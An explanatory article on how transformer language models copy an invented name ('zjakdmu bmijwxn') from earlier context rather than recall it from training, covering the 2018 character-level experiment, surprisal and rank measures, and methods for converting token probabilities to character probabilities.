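# How Transformer Language Models Copy Names from Distant Context, and How Invented Names Separate Copying from Recall

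## What a language model predicts, and the two places a word can come from

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots run on large language models, most of which are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. When a transformer writes a person's name correctly, it may have copied the name from earlier in the same text or recalled it from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The output looks the same either way, which is a problem for anyone who gives a model a contract or a novel and wants answers that come from that document.

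### Predicting one token at a time

A language model predicts tokens. A token can be a single character. *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues, 2018) trains a model on Wikipedia text reduced to 27 symbols, the lowercase letters and the space. Most current models use longer tokens. One common method builds them by merging the two neighboring symbols that occur together most often in a large body of text, then repeating this thousands of times. Common words end up as single tokens, and rarer ones stay in pieces. The tokenizer can still represent a name that nobody has ever written, because it can fall back on single letters if necessary.

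Whatever the unit, the model arrives at a probability for a whole text by multiplication. If the tokens are $t_0, t_1, \dots, t_L$, then

$$\Pr(t_{0:L}) = P(t_0)\prod_{i=1}^{L}\Pr(t_i \mid t_{0:i-1})$$

A character model computes the probability of "cat" as the probability of "c", times the probability of "a" after "c", times the probability of "t" after "ca". This formula is exact, by a standard rule of probability, but the network only estimates each factor.

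The network can take in only a limited stretch of preceding text, called the context window, when it estimates a factor, so it cannot copy a name that has dropped out of the window. In Al-Rfou and colleagues' model, the window was 512 characters, or about ninety words. The share of cases in which the model ranked the correct next character first rose from 71.1% with only 32 characters of context to 75.9% with the full window. Windows have since grown, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, put them at tens or hundreds of thousands of words, or more.

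People use these probabilities in two ways. To generate text, software picks a token according to its probability, appends it to the text and runs the model again. To score text, an experimenter takes an existing continuation and reads off the probability the model gave each token. After each step, the experimenter supplies the true token, even if the model ranked another one first. Jurafsky and Martin define this practice, called teacher forcing, as part of training, but it works the same way in scoring.

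The idea is older than neural language models. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter and told them the right letter whenever they missed. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, the player guessed all of "the" but had to be told the first three letters of "room" before guessing the "m". Most wrong guesses came near the beginnings of words. Al-Rfou and colleagues found the same pattern in their transformer, whose predictions were least certain at the first letter of a word and became more certain as the word went on.

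Under teacher forcing, a model that gives a low probability to the first letter of a surname still receives that letter before it predicts the second, so one miss does not carry over to the rest of the name. In free generation, the text would have continued from the wrong letter. The scores therefore show separately how much probability the model gave to the start of the name and how well it predicted the rest. Researchers usually report the scores as ranks (the right token's position among the candidates) or as surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability).

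During training, the model assigns probabilities to tokens in the same way, but after each batch of text an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the correct tokens would have received higher probabilities. The weights do not change after training ends. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt changes only the context and the temporary activity inside the network. A name that first appears in the prompt is therefore not stored in the weights, and if the model reproduces it later in the same text, the spelling must have come from somewhere other than the weights.

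### Attention in outline

That route is attention, the part of a transformer that carries information from one position in the text to another. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain it in an earlier draft of the textbook. At each position the network holds a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token there and what lower layers have added about its surroundings. From this vector the network computes three more, called the query, the key, and the value. The query represents the current position when the network compares it with others, and the key represents a position it is compared with. The value is the content a position contributes if its key matches the query well.

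The network takes the query at position $i$, multiplies it with the key of every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and scales the results by the square root of the key's length $d_k$. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

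The sum excludes later positions because the model has to predict them. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, so heads can specialize. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. The model of Al-Rfou and colleagues had only two per layer, but it had 64 layers.

A transformer compares a query with a key in one step, whether the two positions are neighbors or 400 characters apart. Earlier recurrent networks had to pass information forward one position at a time and could lose it on the way. Al-Rfou and colleagues suspected that this difference explained why their transformer did better, and they expected it to make copying over long distances easy. The architecture makes such copying possible, but some head still has to form queries that match the right earlier position, and its output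 has to raise the probability of the right token. The best-known mechanism for this is the induction head, which finds an earlier match for the current text and raises the probability of whatever followed it.

### Copying, recall and inference

Suppose a model receives this text and has to continue it:

> Virginia Woolf spoke at two Cambridge colleges in 1928, and a book came out of the lectures. The author of *A Room of One's Own* is

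A good model will continue with "Virginia Woolf". It may have copied the name from the first sentence, which mentions no one else. It may equally have recalled the name from training, since Jurafsky and Martin use the second sentence, on its own, as an example of a fact that a model can learn by predicting text.

If the model still produces the name after we delete the first sentence, it can recall the name, but this does not show that it relied on recall when the sentence was there. Copying and recall may also both contribute to the same prediction, each raising the name's probability somewhat.

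There is some evidence that this distinction corresponds to a difference inside the models. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) asked small models questions they could answer either from memory or with a different answer planted in the context. Adding a fixed vector to the models' internal state at a chosen layer often switched the output from one answer to the other.

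A correct prediction can also come from inference, in which the model uses general regularities rather than a stored link to that particular word or an earlier occurrence of it. Grammar is the simplest case. After "the keys to the cabinet", English requires "are" rather than "is" because "keys" is plural. Topic also helps, since an article about a Tudor court makes some names likelier than others before any has appeared.

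Inference is easy to mistake for recall. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored the writer's birthplace, or it may only have inferred the country from a Swedish-sounding name. The researchers built datasets that separate exact recall from such heuristics, from guesswork and from generic language modeling, then examined which parts of the network mattered in each. Feedforward sublayers (the parts of each layer that process one position at a time) in the middle of the network were important for exact recall, while later ones at the last token were critical for heuristics and guesswork. Studies that treat all correct answers as "knowledge" therefore obscure differences in how the model produced them.

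Spelling patterns matter most for a character model. Al-Rfou and colleagues gave theirs a passage about Mary, Queen of Scots, ending in "this could have been pr", and listed every completion of the word with a probability above 0.001. All were real or plausible English words, including "proofed". The model gave the non-word "prz" a lower probability than "predictable", even though "prz" is much shorter. A model that has learned such patterns can get many letters of an ordinary name right without having seen that name anywhere.

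The top completion was "proven", with a probability of 0.529. That word also occurs in the passage, eight words before the break. The third completion, "proof", occurs in the passage too. But "proven" also fits the grammar, suits the topic of a trial and is a common English word, so it might well have come first without the earlier occurrence. We can't tell from the probabilities alone which of these factors made it the top completion.

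### Copying is itself learned

Copying depends on training, as recall does, even though the copied word comes from the text. A transformer with random weights has attention heads but does not copy anything. It learns to copy during training, and this ability depends on what the training data look like.

The clearest early evidence comes from experiments with images. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) trained models on sequences of labeled handwritten characters, then tested whether they could label characters from classes they had never seen, using only the examples in the current sequence. Transformers acquired this ability only when the training data had many rare classes and were bursty, meaning that members of a class came in clusters. Burstier data made the models better at using the sequence and worse at storing labels in their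 weights. A model could do both when a few classes were very common and most were rare, which is roughly how words are distributed in natural language.

"Only" may be slightly too strong as a general rule. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) summarizes the later work as showing that, without these properties, the ability emerges after much more training or not at all.

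*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives two measures of how much a model can gain from copying in text. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token. Reliability is the share of those repeats where the next token also matches the one that followed the earlier occurrence. If four tokens in a ten-token sequence are repeats, and two of those four are followed by the same token as before, frequency is 0.4 and reliability is 0.5. If reliability were near zero, a model that copied would mostly be wrong, so training would not favor copying.

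Recall can also replace copying as training continues. According to *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), rare classes first push a model toward using the context, but the model learns a class in its weights after seeing enough examples of it. By the end of training, a model may be able to recall a name that it could only copy earlier.

Copying and recall both depend on the weights, so a word the model produces always comes partly from training. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether the model would have produced the same word if it had not appeared earlier in the text.

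### Why names are the natural test case

Most words are poor evidence of whether a model copied a word from the context or recalled it from training. "The" will appear in any English text whether or not it has already appeared. A person's name is unlikely to appear in a randomly chosen text, but once it has appeared, it is very likely to appear again.

Kenneth Church measured the size of this effect in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (2000). He split each Associated Press newswire story in two and checked how often a word in the first half appeared again in the second. Of the 1,143 stories from 1990 that had "hostages" in the first half, 638 (56%) also had it in the second half, compared with 1.5% of all stories.

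The chance that a story mentioned Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama whom American forces captured in January 1990, was about $p = 0.006$. If mentions were independent, the chance of two would be $p^2$, or about 1 in 28,000. Church found that it was about $0.75p$, or 1 in 220, which is why the paper's subtitle is "the chance of two Noriegas is closer to p/2 than p²".

The effect varies a great deal from word to word, as these figures from the 1990 newswire show:

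| Word | Chance of appearing in the second half of a story | Same chance if the word was in the first half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aristide | 0.0006 | 0.90 |
| Noriega | 0.0079 | 0.71 |
| Escobar | 0.0011 | 0.47 |
| Kennedy | 0.012 | 0.27 |
| John | 0.068 | 0.18 |
| except | 0.016 | 0.049 |

An earlier mention multiplied the chance of "Aristide" by 1,500 and the chance of "John" by less than three. Many people are named John, and a story that quotes one of them need not mention him again, whereas a story that mentions Aristide is probably about him. Church also found that the chance of a second mention hardly depends on how common a word is, although the chance of the first does. *Know thy corpus!* (2020) restates the result as a rule that a topical word appears twice with a probability of about $p/2$. The rule is useful, but the table shows how rough it is.

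Fiction behaves similarly over longer stretches. In *Don Quixote*, "Quijote" and "Sancho" cluster far more than they would by chance, and most of the strongly clustered words listed in *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) are the names of main characters. The clusters have gaps between them. *An Annotated Dataset of Coreference in English Literature* (2019) traces Basil Hallward through *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, where he disappears from the story several times and then returns to its center. Even the narrator of *Gulliver's Travels* goes unmentioned for several hundred words at one point. To predict such texts well, a model has to use context from before these gaps.

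Real names make it hard to tell copying from recall, because the people whose names recur most in the news are also the people a model has read most about in training. A correct "Noriega" late in a story could be copied from earlier in the story or recalled from training. An invented name can recur in a text just as a real one does, but it has no history in the training data, so Al-Rfou and colleagues put one into the passage about Mary, Queen of Scots.

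## The 2018 experiment with an invented name

Al-Rfou and colleagues used the name "zjakdmu bmijwxn" to check whether attention makes long-distance copying easy, as they expected. The check is a small part of their paper, which is mainly about beating recurrent networks at predicting text. But it already has what a test of this kind needs: a nonce name (an invented name with no known use), an earlier occurrence to copy from (the source), a later occurrence to score (the target), and a comparison text that lacks the source.

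### The model and its training text

The 64-layer network has about 235 million parameters, or weights. About 16 million of them are used only in training, when the network also has to predict characters from its intermediate layers and predict two steps ahead. Al-Rfou and colleagues added these tasks because networks with more than ten layers learned slowly and predicted poorly without them.

This transformer processes the preceding 512 characters from scratch for every character it predicts, so older text can affect the prediction only through the weights. Recurrent networks of the time usually passed their internal state from one stretch of text to the next, which made it hard to tell how far back their information came from.

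One of the rival systems in the paper used dynamic evaluation, which keeps adjusting a model's weights on the test text after training. Such a system could store an invented name in its weights after processing it once, and the test would then no longer separate copying from recall.

The training text was text8, a standard dataset. *About the Test Data* (Mahoney, 2006) describes how it was prepared. Mahoney started from a copy of the English Wikipedia of March 3, 2006, and removed tables, citations and markup. He converted capitals to lowercase, spelled out digits (so that "20" became "two zero") and replaced every remaining run of characters outside a–z with a single space. The first 100 million characters of the result make up text8. Al-Rfou and colleagues trained on 90 million of them and split the rest equally between tuning and testing.

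The model therefore has more than two parameters for every character it trained on. With that much room to memorize, it could plausibly be recalling a real name from training when it gets one right, rather than copying it from the context. The cleaning also removes capital letters and punctuation, so "zjakdmu bmijwxn" can be recognized as a name only by its place in the sentence.

### Three edits to one passage

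The passage comes from the test portion of text8, so the model had not trained on it. It concerns the inquiry into letters that Scottish lords produced as evidence against Mary, and the Elizabeth in it is Elizabeth I of England. The researchers split the passage into a seed of 512 characters, which the model receives as context, and a continuation, which they score. The seed names Elizabeth twice and the continuation names her again. They changed all three mentions:

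| Place | Original | Edited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed, first mention | unless elizabeth would guarantee | unless zjakdmu bmijwxn would guarantee |
| Seed, second mention | which elizabeth would not do | which she would not do |
| Continuation | elizabeth | zjakdmu bmijwxn |

The first edit creates the source, using an invented name because a model could produce "Elizabeth" from the topic alone. The invented name takes the same grammatical role, so the sentence still reads as one about a person. The edit to the continuation creates the target where the original text names Elizabeth again, so the invented name returns at a natural point.

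Changing the second "elizabeth" to "she" makes the result much easier to interpret. If the researchers had left the name alone, the seed would have contained a real name in a similar role, closer to the target than the invented one, and the model could have copied that instead. If they had put the invented name there too, the model would have had two sources to copy from, the nearer one about 384 characters from the target. The two invented words would also have already recurred together once, which might have made the model more likely to predict them together again.

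With "she" in that place, the only earlier occurrence of the invented name is 434 characters before the target. This adds only about 50 characters of distance but, more importantly, means that a successful copy must have come from that occurrence.

The invented name is six characters longer than "elizabeth" and "she" is six characters shorter, so the edited seed still has 512 characters. A shift in position could in principle affect the model, because it learned a separate vector for each of its 512 positions in every layer. But the 319 characters after the second edit are identical in both versions and occupy the same positions.

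### The result with the edited seed

Al-Rfou and colleagues gave the model the edited seed and scored the edited continuation under teacher forcing, recording how high the model ranked each correct character. The first "z" was unexpected, but given that letter, the model correctly predicted the rest of "zjakdmu". It ranked the "b" of the surname second and, given the "b", predicted the rest of "bmijwxn".

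A miss on the first letter is not surprising, because many words could have come at that point and the text did not have to name this person again. Once the "z" is there, a network that has learned to look for matching letters earlier in the text can easily find the place to copy from, because the edited seed contains no other "z".

Al-Rfou and colleagues point out that the model copied the invented word when it could have completed one of the real words with "z" that it had learned in training. This is more impressive given how Mahoney prepared text8. He replaced every digit 0 in the articles with the word "zero", so a "z" at the start of a word must very often have come before an "e" in training. The model still predicted "j", which almost never follows "z" in English.

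The model ranked "b" second, which the researchers interpret as uncertainty about whether a surname would follow. That seems reasonable, since writers often give a full name once and only part of it afterwards. Predicting the letter after "b" was arguably a harder test. Many English words begin with "b", and the seed contains "by", "be" and "been", yet the model continued with "m".

### The same continuation after the original seed

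In the second condition, the researchers put the original seed, which mentioned Elizabeth twice, before the edited continuation. The seed did not contain the invented name, and the model could not predict it. The researchers concluded that the model had copied the name from the context in the first condition, and that knowledge from training had not made it predictable.

It was worth testing whether the model could guess "zjakdmu bmijwxn" without copying it, because a string that looks random to a person is not necessarily random to a model. Wikipedia has many foreign names, abbreviations and typing errors, so 90 million characters of it may contain fragments of almost any string. Teacher forcing could also account for some of the good predictions for the last letters of a name, because the model has just received the correct letters before them.

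The second condition controls for all of these possibilities. The model has the same weights and receives nearly the same passage about the same trial, along with the same letters of the target name one by one. If any of these were enough to predict the name, the model would have predicted it in this condition too.

The letter "z" appears twice in the original seed, both times in "elizabeth", where "a" follows it. A model that only copied the letter after the previous "z" would have predicted "a" instead of "j".

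However, the comparison is flawed because the edited seed both adds an invented name and removes "elizabeth" from the context. It replaces one "elizabeth" with "zjakdmu bmijwxn" and the other with "she". After the original seed, "elizabeth" is a strong candidate for the next mention of the queen, and any probability the model gives to "e" is unavailable for "z". After the edited seed, "elizabeth" is a much weaker candidate, so the first "z" could rank higher even without any copying.

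This explanation fails for the later letters. Once the model has received "zj", "elizabeth" is no longer a possible continuation in either condition, so its absence from the edited seed cannot help the model predict "a", "k" and "d". The word "she" doesn't show how to spell the name either, so the model must get the spelling from the source. The main conclusion still holds despite the flaw, but comparing the two conditions is a poor way to measure how much the source helped with the first letter.

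### What a single example can support

Al-Rfou and colleagues tested one invented name in one passage, at one distance, with one model, and reported no averages across cases.

One case is enough to show that the model copied the name this time. Excluding the first "z", the "b" and the space between the words, the model had to predict twelve letters. A program that guessed at random among the 27 symbols would get all twelve right about once in 150 quadrillion attempts. Real letter frequencies would improve these odds, but the second condition rules out a large improvement. The researchers conclude that the network can exploit dependencies more than 400 characters apart, and this one success supports that conclusion because it is a claim about what the network can do.

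The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often the network copies a distant name than of whether it can. The twelve correct letters in the name are not twelve independent tests, because once the model has found the source, it can keep following it. In another passage, several words might have begun like the invented name, and the model might have followed the wrong one. The choice of letters probably helped too, because an invented name made of common syllables would have had more competition from English words and other parts of the seed. The researchers tried only one distance, so we don't know whether the model would have copied better from 100 characters away or worse from 500.

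They reported the test only for the 64-layer model, not the 12-layer version, and did not run it on a recurrent network. The result is consistent with their suggestion that transformers do better because attention reaches distant text directly, but it can't confirm this, since a recurrent network might have copied the name too.

### Why average loss does not fill the gap

One measurement in the paper covers millions of characters. The researchers gave the model contexts of different lengths and computed its loss, the average surprisal in bits per character, on the test text. The loss was 1.34 bits with 32 characters of context, 1.26 with 64, 1.20 with 128, 1.16 with 256 and 1.13 with 512. Mahoney cites estimates of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character for English written in the same 27-character alphabet, based on how well people guess the next letter.

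Each doubling of the context helped less than the one before, and going from 512 to 1,024 characters did not help at all. This was probably a limit of the 2018 model, because later models benefited from context beyond 512 characters on the same dataset. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, let each attention head learn how far back to attend. Their models kept improving as they raised the maximum span, and the best one, with a maximum of 8,192 characters, reached 1.07 bits.

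More context can improve a model's predictions in many ways besides copying. It can reveal the subject of an article, the tense of a story or the start of a long sentence. The fall from 1.34 to 1.13 bits per character is therefore not, by itself, evidence of copying on a large scale. A model could achieve this fall by predicting every character 0.21 bits better, or by predicting 5% of the characters 4.2 bits better and leaving the rest unchanged. The second pattern would look more like copying, but both produce the same average.

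Long repeated strings are also rare at this range. Mahoney measured the distance back to the previous occurrence of a string in the uncleaned Wikipedia file. For strings of eight characters, it was most often at least 100,000 characters. Most such strings therefore have no source within a window of 512 characters, so even perfect copying would help a model only occasionally.

Work on much larger models has measured how unevenly the benefit of distant text is spread. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, computed for each token $x_i$ how much its log probability rises when the model has the full context $l_i$ and not just a short context $s_i$, such as the last 64 tokens:

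$$\mathrm{gain}(x_i) = \log P(x_i \mid l_i) - \log P(x_i \mid s_i)$$

In a collection of government reports, most tokens gained less than 0.5 in log probability from the full context. Fewer than 10% gained more than 2, which made the correct token over seven times as probable. Perplexity, a standard score computed from the average loss over all tokens, had almost no correlation with models' performance on long-text tasks. When Fang and colleagues computed it only over tokens that the full context made much more predictable, the correlation was −0.96 (lower perplexity is better, so a useful score should correlate negatively). A large gain makes a token worth examining, but it doesn't prove that the model copied the token, since distant text can also help by establishing the topic.

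Average loss can hide a failed copy as well as a successful one. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, studied models that have to repeat a string of zeros and ones. They proved, for a broad class of transformers, that if a model copies every opening stretch of some infinite string with complete certainty, it will copy some other strings wrongly, even though its average loss on those strings approaches zero as they get longer.

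In the experiments, one string consisted entirely of 0s and the other was identical except for a 1 at the end. As the strings grew, the probability of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed, while the average losses on the two strings moved closer together. This happened in a small transformer trained only to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B, a general language model. The average losses moved closer because, in a string of $N$ characters, a single error with a loss of $\ell$ adds only $\ell/N$ to the average.

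If the invented name had been part of the five million characters of test text, and the model had failed to predict any of its twelve letters, with a loss of ten bits on each, the average loss would have risen by 0.000024 bits per character. That is far too small a change to show up in a figure rounded to 1.13.

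## Measuring copying character by character

Al-Rfou and colleagues judged the copy of "zjakdmu bmijwxn" by the rank of each correct character. Ranks are enough to show that the model copied the name, but they reveal little about how strongly it predicted each letter. The model's probabilities measure this, and comparing them across two contexts also shows how much the prediction depended on the source occurrence.

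### Rank, surprisal and entropy

At each position, the model gives every candidate character $c$ a probability $P(c)$. If $x$ is the correct character, then

$$\mathrm{rank}(x) = 1 + \#\{c : P(c) > P(x)\}$$

$$\mathrm{surprisal}(x) = -\log_2 P(x)$$

$$\mathrm{entropy} = -\sum_c P(c)\,\log_2 P(c)$$

Rank is one more than the number of candidates with a higher probability than the correct character. Surprisal is 0 if the model is certain of the correct character, and it grows by one bit each time that character's probability halves. Entropy is the average surprisal if the model's probabilities are right. It depends on how widely the model spreads its probability, not on which character is correct.

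The three measures can disagree, as these made-up predictions over an alphabet of 27 symbols show:

| Probability of the correct character | Probabilities of the other 26 | Rank | Surprisal (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | equal shares of 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | five at 0.16, the rest at 0 | 1 | 2.32 | 2.58 |
| 0.40 | one at 0.60, the rest at 0 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
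| 0.005 | one at 0.99, the rest share 0.005 | 2 | 7.64 | 0.11 |

A character can rank first with a probability of 0.20 or second with a probability of 0.40, because rank depends on the probabilities of the other characters. In the last row, the model assigns a high probability to the wrong character. The entropy is as low as for a nearly certain correct prediction, so low entropy doesn't show that the model copied the right name. It may be copying a different one.

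Differences in probability compound over a whole name. Suppose the twelve letters after the "z" and the "b" in the invented name all rank first. If each has a probability of 0.99, their combined probability is 0.89. If each has a probability of 0.20, the combined probability is 1 in 244 million. A chart of ranks would look the same in both cases. A letter can rank first among 27 candidates with a probability only slightly above 1/27.

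Studies of human prediction have this limitation. In a second version of his guessing game, Shannon had the player keep guessing until the letter was right, and recorded the number of guesses, which is the letter's rank. The player got 79 of 102 symbols on the first guess and 8 on the second, while 8 took more than five guesses. Such counts only put bounds on the entropy of English. For a reader who knew the preceding 100 letters, the bounds are 0.65 and 1.24 bits per character.

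In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney attributes the gap to many different distributions producing the same ranking. He had a compression program play the game on *Alice in Wonderland* because he could read its probabilities as well as its ranks. The ranks put the figure between 1.30 and 2.32 bits per character, and the true value for that program was 1.97. In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) inferred human players' probabilities from the size of their bets on the next letter. Language models don't need to bet because they output their probabilities directly.

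Rank is still a reasonable way to show that a copy happened, though surprisal is better for measuring how strong it was. Anyone can read a chart of ranks without knowing about logarithms, and a rank of 1 means that always picking the most likely character would have produced the correct one. Rank also stays the same if we make the model's distribution sharper or flatter without reordering the candidates, as the "temperature" setting does, while surprisal changes a lot.

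### The first letter and the rest

The surprisal of a name is the sum of the surprisals of its characters, each given the ones before it:

$$-\log_2 P(\text{zjakdmu}) = -\log_2 P(\text{z}) - \log_2 P(\text{j} \mid \text{z}) - \dots - \log_2 P(\text{u} \mid \text{zjakdm})$$

The first term mostly reflects whether the model predicted a mention of this person at this point. The remaining terms reflect whether it could spell the name once the mention had begun. A model can copy the spelling perfectly and still have high surprisal on the first letter.

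Averaging over the whole name hides this. If the "z" has a surprisal of 7 bits and each of the six other letters has 0.05 bits, the average is 1.04 bits per character. That is close to the 1.13 that the 2018 model scored on ordinary Wikipedia text, so an almost perfect copy would look like ordinary English.

Predicting that a name will be mentioned is easier to separate from predicting its spelling for some names than for others. After a "z", few continuations other than the invented name are likely, whereas after a "b", the prediction of the next letter still depends on whether a surname is coming at all. An experimenter who wants to separate the two should therefore choose a name with an unusual first letter, or treat the first two letters as a unit.

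Surprisal also falls over the course of ordinary words. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, measured this in a billion-parameter model that predicts bytes, the units in which computers store text (one per English letter). About 57% of bytes had a surprisal below 0.1 bits, while 7% had more than 4 bits. The high-surprisal bytes clustered near the boundaries of word-like chunks. We would therefore expect surprisal to start high and drop in any word the model can spell, whether it copied the word or recalled it.

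### Could the letters be right by luck?

The earlier estimate of one in 150 quadrillion for twelve random guesses counted the space as a possible guess. With only the 26 letters to choose from, the chance is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{26}\right)^{12} \approx 10^{-17}$$

Guessing uniformly among 26 letters gives a loss of $\log_2 26 = 4.70$ bits per letter, or 56.4 bits for a twelve-letter name. A trained model predicts spelling better than that, so we have to measure its actual loss on the name in a context that doesn't already contain it.

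### Two contexts and two continuations

Pairing the original or edited context with the original or edited continuation gives four combinations. The 2018 test covered two of them, the edited continuation after each context. Elsewhere in their paper, Al-Rfou and colleagues illustrate ordinary prediction by plotting rank, surprisal and entropy for the unaltered passage, which is the third combination. They do not report the fourth, the original continuation after the edited context.

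To see what all four would add, suppose that we measured the surprisal of each whole name and got these made-up values, in bits:

| Context | "elizabeth" | "zjakdmu bmijwxn" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, which names Elizabeth twice | 3 | 70 |
| Edited, which has only the invented name | 8 | 10 |

The edited context never mentions Elizabeth, so the 8 bits measure how well the model can produce her name from recall or inference. Nine random letters would take 42 bits. The model would need 34 fewer without copying the name, by using what it knows about English spelling and about Mary, Queen of Scots. With the unaltered passage alone, we would have only the 3-bit figure, which copying and recall may both have lowered.

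We can define the *copying gain* as the difference in log probability of the same continuation under two contexts, one that contains a source occurrence and one that does not. For character $x_i$ of the name, it is

$$g_i = \log_2 P(x_i \mid \text{source context},\, x_{<i}) - \log_2 P(x_i \mid \text{control context},\, x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the text of the continuation before that character. The gain for the whole name is the sum of the $g_i$. A gain of 10 bits means that the source context made the name about a thousand times as probable. The gain that Fang and colleagues computed has the same form, but they compared a long context with a short one, which may differ in topic as well. Here the two contexts have the same length and nearly the same words.

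In the example, the invented name gains 60 bits and "elizabeth" gains 5. A name that starts with a surprisal of 8 bits cannot gain more than 8, however strongly the model copies it, so the difference does not show that the model copies invented names more readily than real ones. The main reason for using an invented name is that real names have little room to improve.

The gain also reflects differences in probability that don't change a letter's rank. For example, the twelve later letters might have a total surprisal of 56.4 bits in the control context. If the source context raises each letter's probability to 0.99, the gain is 56.2 bits. If it raises each to only 0.20, the gain is 28.5 bits, about half as much, even though all twelve letters may rank first in both cases.

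Averaging the gains for the two names also cancels a possible error on the first letter. The edits might make the model less likely to predict any person's name at this point, which would lower the gain for the invented name and raise the gain for "elizabeth" by the same amount. Averaging does not cancel the effect of competition between the names, which raises both gains.

### Models that predict longer tokens

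All of this is easy with a model that predicts single characters, but few current models work that way. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) describes longer units, called subword tokens, as the default interface between text and language models. A model that uses them might split "zjakdmu" into "z", "jak", "d" and "mu". The ranks of these pieces are hard to interpret because each piece competes with tens of thousands of other tokens and the pieces differ in length.

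How a name is split into tokens can also affect its probability. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) compared character strings that narrowly made it into a tokenizer's vocabulary with strings that narrowly missed it. They estimate that models with 850 million parameters give a string about 2.7 times as much probability, on average, when it is one token as when it is two. In small models the factor was as high as 17. This is a reason not to compare an invented name in five pieces directly with a common name that is one token. The copying gain is safer because it compares a name with itself, split the same way both times.

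To get the gain for the whole name, we can add up the surprisals of its tokens, provided the name begins and ends at token boundaries. A curve over single characters is harder to compute. The obvious method fails badly. It tokenizes the text up to the current character, then adds up the probabilities of all tokens that start with the next character. Gaines and Vertanen (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, tried this on the beginning of "yesterday". After "yeste", the model gave "r" a probability of 0.0047. When they removed the tokens of the unfinished word and let the model split it into tokens again, the probability was 0.9999.

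The model could still spell "yesterday", but its training data rarely cut the word off at that point, because the tokenizer normally divides it elsewhere. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, measured the effect of this problem on a large sample of English. OLMo2-1B, a small open model, had a surprisal of 6.94 bits per character with the obvious method, which is worse than guessing uniformly among a hundred characters, and 0.87 with a proper conversion. With an invented name, the obvious method could easily make a model appear to have failed at copying when it had copied the name well.

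### Converting token probabilities

A proper conversion has to consider every way tokens could produce the text so far. For example, suppose a toy model has the tokens "z", "j", "a", "k" and "ja", and its tokenizer always merges neighboring "j" and "a". The text so far is "zj", and we want the probability that "a" comes next.

Suppose that after "z", the model gives "ja" a probability of 0.90 and "j" a probability of 0.05. After "z" and "j" as separate tokens, it gives "a" only 0.02, because that sequence never appeared in training. The text "zj" could be the tokens "z|j" or the beginning of "z|ja", which is much more probable. The obvious method considers only "z|j", so its probability for "a" is 0.02, which is too low.

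Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, call the set of token sequences that could produce a text its covering. Each sequence has to contain the whole text, and its last token may run past the end, but there must be no further tokens after that. The covering of "zj" is "z|j" and "z|ja". The covering of "zja" is "z|ja" and "z|j|a". The probability of a text is the sum over its covering, and dividing one sum by the other gives the answer (the probability of "z" cancels):

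$$P(\text{a} \mid \text{zj}) = \frac{P(\text{zja})}{P(\text{zj})} = \frac{0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.02}{0.90 + 0.05} \approx 0.948$$

Their algorithm builds the covering from left to right. For each new character, it extends every sequence that ends before that character with each token in the vocabulary, then drops the sequences that do not match the character. This is exact, but the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the text. For "Hello, worl", the covering under GPT-2's tokenizer already contains 36,608 sequences.

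The sequence that ends in the token for " world" has 98% of the total probability, so almost all the others hardly matter. Vieira and colleagues therefore also give an approximate version that keeps only the $K$ most probable sequences at each step, ignoring differences in an unfinished last token. They tested it on 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text with Llama 3.1 8B. With $K = 8$, the predictions were almost identical to those with $K = 128$ (an average distance of 0.00004 per byte), and the program processed 27 bytes per second instead of 3.

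Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, keep the covering small in another way. They discard any sequence that the tokenizer would never produce, and search from the end of the text backwards. For "zj", the steps are:

1. List the tokens that could contain the end of the text. "J" and "ja" start with its last letter, and no token starts with "zj".
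2. Tokenize whatever comes before them in the normal way, which gives "z".
3. Keep the combinations that the tokenizer could produce, "z|j" and "z|ja". Their probabilities add up to 0.95.
4. For the next character "a", take the sequences that already have an "a" in that position. Only "z|ja" does, with 0.90.
5. Add the normal tokenization of "zj" followed by any token that starts with "a". The only candidate is "z|j|a", which the tokenizer would have merged, so it contributes nothing.

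The result is 0.90/0.95, or 0.947. After the initial search, the algorithm can reuse its list for the next character, so each additional character takes a roughly constant number of model runs.

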